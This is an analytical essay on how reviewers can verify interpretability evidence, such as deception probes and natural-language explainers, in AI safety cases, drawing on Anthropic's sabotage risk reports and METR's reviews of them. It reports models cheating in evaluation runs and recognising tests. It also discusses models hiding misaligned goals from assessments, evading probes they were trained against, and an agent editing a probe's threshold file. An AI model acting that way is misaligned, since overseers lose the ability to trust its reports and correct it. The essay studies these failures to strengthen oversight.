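The developer says the coding assistant's probe catches 80% of deceptive transcripts and flags 2% of honest ones. Repeating the count on the same transcripts mainly checks the developer's arithmetic. That is worth doing, since the best-known deception probe had a wrongly set threshold, but it won't reveal wrong labels. The reviewer would do better to write new transcripts and keep them from the developer until the probe is final. With 100 new deceptive transcripts, a probe that really catches 80% will usually score between 72% and 88%, so the reviewer could easily tell it from one that catches 60%.

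The tool also has to stay fixed. If a developer tries 20 layers and reports the best one, its score partly reflects luck. One remedy is for the developer to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the probe file before the test. This is a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, so the reviewer can later confirm that the probe in the safety case is the one that was tested.

Other kinds of evidence require more material, and the reviewer often has less to compare at the end.

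| Evidence | What the reviewer needs | What the reviewer can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, probe weights, pooling rule, threshold, labelled transcripts | Two error rates |
| SAE feature | Activations, the SAE, the procedure for choosing and naming features | Whether the feature's name fits new text |
| Activation oracle | Activations, the oracle, every question the developer tried | Share of right answers, where anyone knows the right answer |
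| NLA | Activations, the NLA, the choice of layer and tokens, any grading model and its instructions | How often descriptions mention a theme |
| Written reasoning | Unedited reasoning, the monitor's instructions, an account of any training pressure on the reasoning | Share of known misbehaviour that the monitor catches |

An NLA's wording varies from run to run, but a reviewer can get the same paragraph every time by fixing the random seed. Reproducing the paragraph confirms that the developer quoted the tool correctly, though the paragraph may still be false.

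Much of the published evidence on NLAs also depends on other language models. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work, one Claude model judged whether descriptions matched the text, another carried out the audits, and an automated grader decided which descriptions referred to a test. A reviewer needs to know the exact version of each and the instructions it was given, because a small change in the instructions could change the counts.

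If the grader that checks descriptions for mentions of a test reports a false mention in just one of every 1,000, that is enough to flag about 5% of transcripts. To be 95% confident that the grader errs less often than this, a reviewer would have to read about 3,000 descriptions that don't mention a test and find that the grader judged them all correctly (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). At a minute and a half each, this would take 75 hours.

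### The cost of repeating the result

A reviewer with enough computing power to run a model on the test transcripts also has enough to run a probe. Even a linear probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs less than a ten-thousandth of the arithmetic that running Gemma takes.

An NLA needs much more computation. The half that writes the descriptions is a full copy of the model and writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a transcript takes roughly 500 times as much computation as running the model on it. For 1,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each, the NLA would write 5 billion tokens. Describing only 50 tokens from each transcript reduces this to 25 million, but leaves out 99.5% of the transcripts' tokens.

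A reviewer who does not trust the developer's NLA might want to train another. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on two machines with eight GPUs each, or 576 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $1,700 for one layer, or about $100,000 for every layer of a 60-layer model. Training NLAs for the companies' largest models would cost more, but a well-funded auditor could probably pay for at least a few layers. Getting access to the model would be harder, because training an NLA requires the model's weights, which companies that sell access to closed models guard closely.

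If a reviewer instead uses the developer's explainer, any fault in it carries over to the review, including any failure to detect a flaw in the model it was copied from.

### Whether the people who decide understand the case

A reviewer can reproduce every figure in a safety case even if no one knows what the figures mean for the decision to release a model. Barrett and colleagues worry that hurried or AI-written safety cases hide a lack of understanding, and they propose making that understanding something a reviewer can assess too.

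According to the philosopher Catherine Elgin, to understand a subject is to be committed to a connected body of information that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence and allows useful inferences. By this standard, a manager does not understand a probe if they can recite its false positive rate but have no idea how that rate would change if customers began writing longer prompts.

Under the proposal, the developer writes an "understanding basis" for the safety case. It has to show that the argument is coherent, that it is grounded in evidence, and that it agrees with what outsiders know or explains why it does not. It also has to list the argument's simplifications and show that each is true enough for the decision. Elgin calls simplifications that are true enough "felicitous falsehoods". The statement "this feature represents deception" is a likely example. It may be true enough for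 choosing which transcripts to read, but badly misleading for someone who wants to call a model honest because the feature was inactive.

The decision-maker then signs a personal statement, a small safety case whose main claim is that they understand enough to decide. The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. The decision-maker should be able to explain, reason with, predict from, challenge and revise each of these. The statement also records what they do not understand and whether that matters.

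Researchers could test an executive who relies on an NLA by asking for a prediction. Before they remove every hint of a test from a prompt, the executive would have to say how the NLA's descriptions should change and what it would mean if they did not. Someone who had only read a fluent summary would probably struggle.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people, and they considered the danger that the agent might scheme. They report that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the company's decision, the system and the safety argument. But they played the roles themselves and have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers. The method also adds documents, which a company in a hurry could ask an AI to write, so a reviewer would do better to ask the executive the questions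 in person.

### Interpretability in Anthropic's early risk reports

Anthropic has published the fullest series of documents that resemble safety cases. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company expected to take on. They concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low, but not fully negligible.

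The pilot set up a procedure for outside review. Anthropic (2025) removed some text from the public version. It showed the removed text to an internal team and to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and asked both whether the omissions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared on the same day as the report.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. By sabotage, Anthropic means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The argument rests on four claims:

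1. Anthropic's current training is unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
2. The company's assessment found no such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from that assessment.
4. It is too limited in secret reasoning and long-term planning to do great harm under Anthropic's monitoring.

Interpretability provides some of the evidence for the second and third claims, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and outside testing. Anthropic writes that it has to combine several kinds of evidence because it does not understand its models' internal states well enough for a definitive assessment. It compares this to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in a person either.

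Researchers spent several person-weeks investigating the model's internals, partly by hand and partly with AI agents. Anthropic thinks it likely, though not certain, that this work would have caught misaligned goals active in many different contexts. It does not think the work was likely to catch misalignment that appears only in contexts the researchers did not study.

Suppose "likely" means a 75% chance of detecting broadly active goals, "not likely" means a 15% chance of detecting context-dependent misalignment, and each had a 4% chance of being present before the investigation. If the researchers find nothing, the chance of broadly active goals falls to about 1%, while the chance of context-dependent misalignment falls only to 3.4%.

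Anthropic gives no percentages, so these are invented and outsiders have no count to repeat. To produce one, the same researchers would have to spend the same number of weeks on models with and without hidden goals, without knowing which were which. Anthropic has run related exercises, but most of them tested its automated audit of behaviour. The audit identified seven of ten odd behaviours that researchers had given Claude Sonnet 3.5 through its system prompt. It also rated four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as less aligned than ordinary versions. Anthropic worked hard to make the flaw difficult to find only in the model that tried to please its graders. It acknowledges that it has not fully repeated the exercises with its newest tools or on its most capable models.

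The report then grades the reasons for thinking that each of eight routes to catastrophe is unlikely. It counts interpretability only as part of "lack of propensity", which means evidence that the model does not tend to act on dangerous goals. Anthropic rates lack of propensity as a strong reason to think three of the routes are unlikely: deliberately poor work on safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and sabotaging decisions in governments. It rates monitoring as weak for the first and third, so the argument for those two depends heavily on the assessment of the model's goals.

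Interpretability also helped with the behavioural tests. Anthropic's greatest concern about its assessment was that Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested, so the company ran most of the important tests both normally and with steering directions meant to inhibit this recognition. A reviewer can count how often the model misbehaves under each condition without interpreting a feature or a description. As with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though, the steering may have changed something besides the model's recognition of the test.

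### What METR could check

METR had access to much more evidence than the public when it wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages missing from the public version. It also shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also used outside research and its own tests of Claude models. It does not list activations or interpretability tools among its evidence, and it does not report repeating any of the interpretability work.

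METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, and that the assessment had found no dangerous goals. But METR was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden such goals. This was the only one of the four claims it did not at least mostly agree with.

Part of the reason was evaluation awareness. METR expected that models could recognise the artificial scenarios, and it wanted a deeper analysis of how often this happened and how it changed their behaviour. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the assessment had not caught, which it had found without reading the models' activations. In its tests of how long a task the models could complete, METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs.

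METR thought these doubts weakened Anthropic's argument on three of the eight routes, the same three where Anthropic relies most on lack of propensity. If interpretability could reliably show that a model had no hidden goals, it would help the case most on these routes. Several person-weeks of work with no measured detection rate did not resolve METR's doubts.

The private answers helped METR in a way that a published document could not have. For example, Anthropic told METR that its own experiments with the SHADE-Arena sabotage tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated what Opus 4.6 could do. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

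Anthropic also revised the report in response to the review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but the only redaction was to one minor point, which METR reworded to reveal less about how training had changed between the two models. METR thought it was reasonable to withhold some passages from the public report, and those passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

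METR was more confident partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model, and a safety case written before release cannot cite one.

METR recommended that Anthropic set aside some assessment methods and never train or adjust a model against them. The same advice applies to probes and explainers, which a model can learn to evade if developers use them in training.

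### The August report

Anthropic's confidence fell as its models improved. In April, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models, and argued that its assessment would probably have detected consistent misalignment. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined how reliable that assessment was, but suggested that its reliability was not yet critical because models of this level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August the company had raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

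Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, gives a more elaborate argument, with eight main claims about misalignment. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without Anthropic noticing. Much of the argument depends on this claim, because a clean record is weak evidence about a model that can hide what it does.

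Evidence about a model's goals matters most for the third claim, that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is widespread in its behaviour and still unknown to Anthropic. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims about its experience with earlier models, its attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, the particular training that these models received, and its alignment assessment. Anthropic calls such misalignment "unlikely" based on the assessment alone, and "very unlikely" only when it adds the other three claims.

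The four supports overlap. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, and noticing it depends on much the same methods as the assessment. If those methods miss some kind of misalignment, both supports are weaker.

No claim in this argument is devoted to interpretability. The February report gave interpretability its own heading, but no heading in the August report's section on misalignment mentions it. This suggests that interpretability is at most one contributor to the assessment, which is one of four supports for the third claim. The structure of this safety case sets no precedent for relying on NLAs or probes alone.

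The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review might find mistakes people missed, but Barrett and colleagues' concern applies here too, because a coherent critique by a model is not evidence that the people responsible understand the case.

METR reviewed the misalignment section again in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could again have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

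Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report. Even a reader who fully understood the argument in the public version would therefore have come away too reassured.

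### Closer access and more redactions

Reviewers' access has since improved. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. It also provided company hardware and office space, and gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. If the access extends to activations, METR could run a probe on its own transcripts or ask an explainer its own questions. It did not report doing either in March.

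The public may not see much of what such reviewers find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a different subject, how much AI speeds up the company's own research, but it shows how closer access can work. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers progress faster.

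METR was able to disclose that the redactions existed, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is far better than no disclosure, but much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and someone who cannot see it cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

Interpretability evidence could easily end up in the same position. Activations and explainers reveal a lot about a company's model, and publishing a probe might help people evade it. A developer could let a reviewer test the tool in private and publish only the result. If the tool is a probe, the reviewer could publish its error rate on secret transcripts, and outsiders could at least compare that rate with the developer's figure. With an explainer, outsiders would have to rely on the reviewer's opinion of explanations they aren't allowed to read.

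### Arguing that a model is not capable enough

A developer can avoid many of these difficulties by arguing that a model could not do serious harm even if it had bad goals. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case like this for scheming in 2025. They tested whether models could reason their way around oversight and understood their own situation well enough to scheme. If a model fails such tests, the developer does not need to know its goals.

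The evidence is also easier to check than a reading of activations. A reviewer needs the tasks, the scoring rules, permission to run the model, and enough time to try to get better performance from it than the developer did.

Barrett and colleagues used Google DeepMind's case, and an external review of it that one of them led, in their work on the fictional robotics company. The exercise shows how much a customer must still establish after a developer has made its argument about the model. The company needed its own argument that people would detect bad code and withdraw it in time. Barrett and colleagues raised three timing problems: the delay between detecting a problem and responding, growth in the AI's abilities during the period the claim covers, and code already in shipped robots. A detector that notices sabotage late does not help with robots that are already working next to people.

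The team also identified attacks on the safety evidence as a possible source of risk. For example, if a coding agent can edit the file that holds a probe's threshold, the probe's error rates no longer apply to the running detector. Barrett and colleagues add that customers would benefit from safety cases for the models they buy, which they could build into their own safety cases, but that frontier developers do not currently provide them.

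As models improve, it becomes harder to argue that they are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities. METR's other major objection in March was that Anthropic had very little evidence of the upper limits of what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up. METR could not tell how much pressure they had felt.

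Anthropic called its argument on this point more tenuous than for any earlier model. Yet in October, limited ability was still METR's main reason for accepting that the risk was low. When that reason no longer holds, developers will need much better evidence of what their models tend to do, and they will have to decide which claims a detector or an explainer can support.

### One claim written twice

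Suppose the maker of the coding assistant wants to claim that the assistant does not hide failed checks from its users. It could support this with the probe from the earlier example:

> We finalized the probe before the trial began. We ran it on 100,000 sessions from real use, and it flagged about 2,000. Reviewers examined every flagged session and found none in which the assistant hid a failed check. On new test transcripts, the probe caught 80% of such cases. We are therefore 95% confident that the assistant hid a failed check in fewer than two of the 100,000 sessions.

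If there had been two such sessions, the probe would have missed both only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). For the conclusion to follow, the company must state these assumptions:

- Hidden failures in real use resemble those in the test transcripts closely enough for the 80% to apply.
- The probe's misses are independent, so there is no kind of hidden failure that it always misses.
- The labels on the test transcripts are right, and the reviewers would have recognised a hidden failure among the flagged sessions.
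- Nobody trained the assistant against the probe or anything similar to it.
- Later sessions will be like those in the trial, if the company wants the claim to cover them.

The company could instead support the claim with an NLA:

> In 200 staged sessions, the assistant reported every failed check. An NLA described 50 tokens from each session. Many descriptions mentioned that the user was relying on the result, and none mentioned concealment or a test. When we inhibited the assistant's recognition of tests, it still reported every failure. We conclude that it reports failures because the user needs to know about them, and we expect it to do the same in real use.

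This version requires different assumptions:

- The NLA would have mentioned concealment or a test if either had been present in the assistant's activations. The company should give the rate at which it does so on model organisms that hide failures.
- The relevant information was present at the layer and the tokens that the company chose to read.
- The descriptions reflect the assistant's internal state. A strong language model that reads only the transcripts should not produce the same remarks.
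- The NLA did not learn to ignore the flaw by starting from a model that already had it.
- Whoever or whatever sorted the descriptions did so correctly.
- The reason in the descriptions is what makes the assistant report failures, and it will still do so outside the staged sessions.

The NLA version is more ambitious because it gives a reason to expect good behaviour in situations the company has not observed. The probe version covers only the sessions in the trial unless the company adds the last assumption on its list.

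A flaw in the probe also affects the safety case differently from a flaw in the NLA. Suppose a reviewer collects 100 realistic examples of hidden failures and the probe catches only 30. The same clean trial would then support a weaker claim, that the assistant hid a failure in fewer than nine of the 100,000 sessions (the probe would miss all nine with probability 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). If the reviewer instead runs the NLA on a model organism that hides failures and gets the same reassuring descriptions, the company can't replace its claim with a weaker numerical one. It can still report that the assistant disclosed every failure in 200 staged sessions, with and without the steering, but it loses its explanation of why the assistant would keep doing so.
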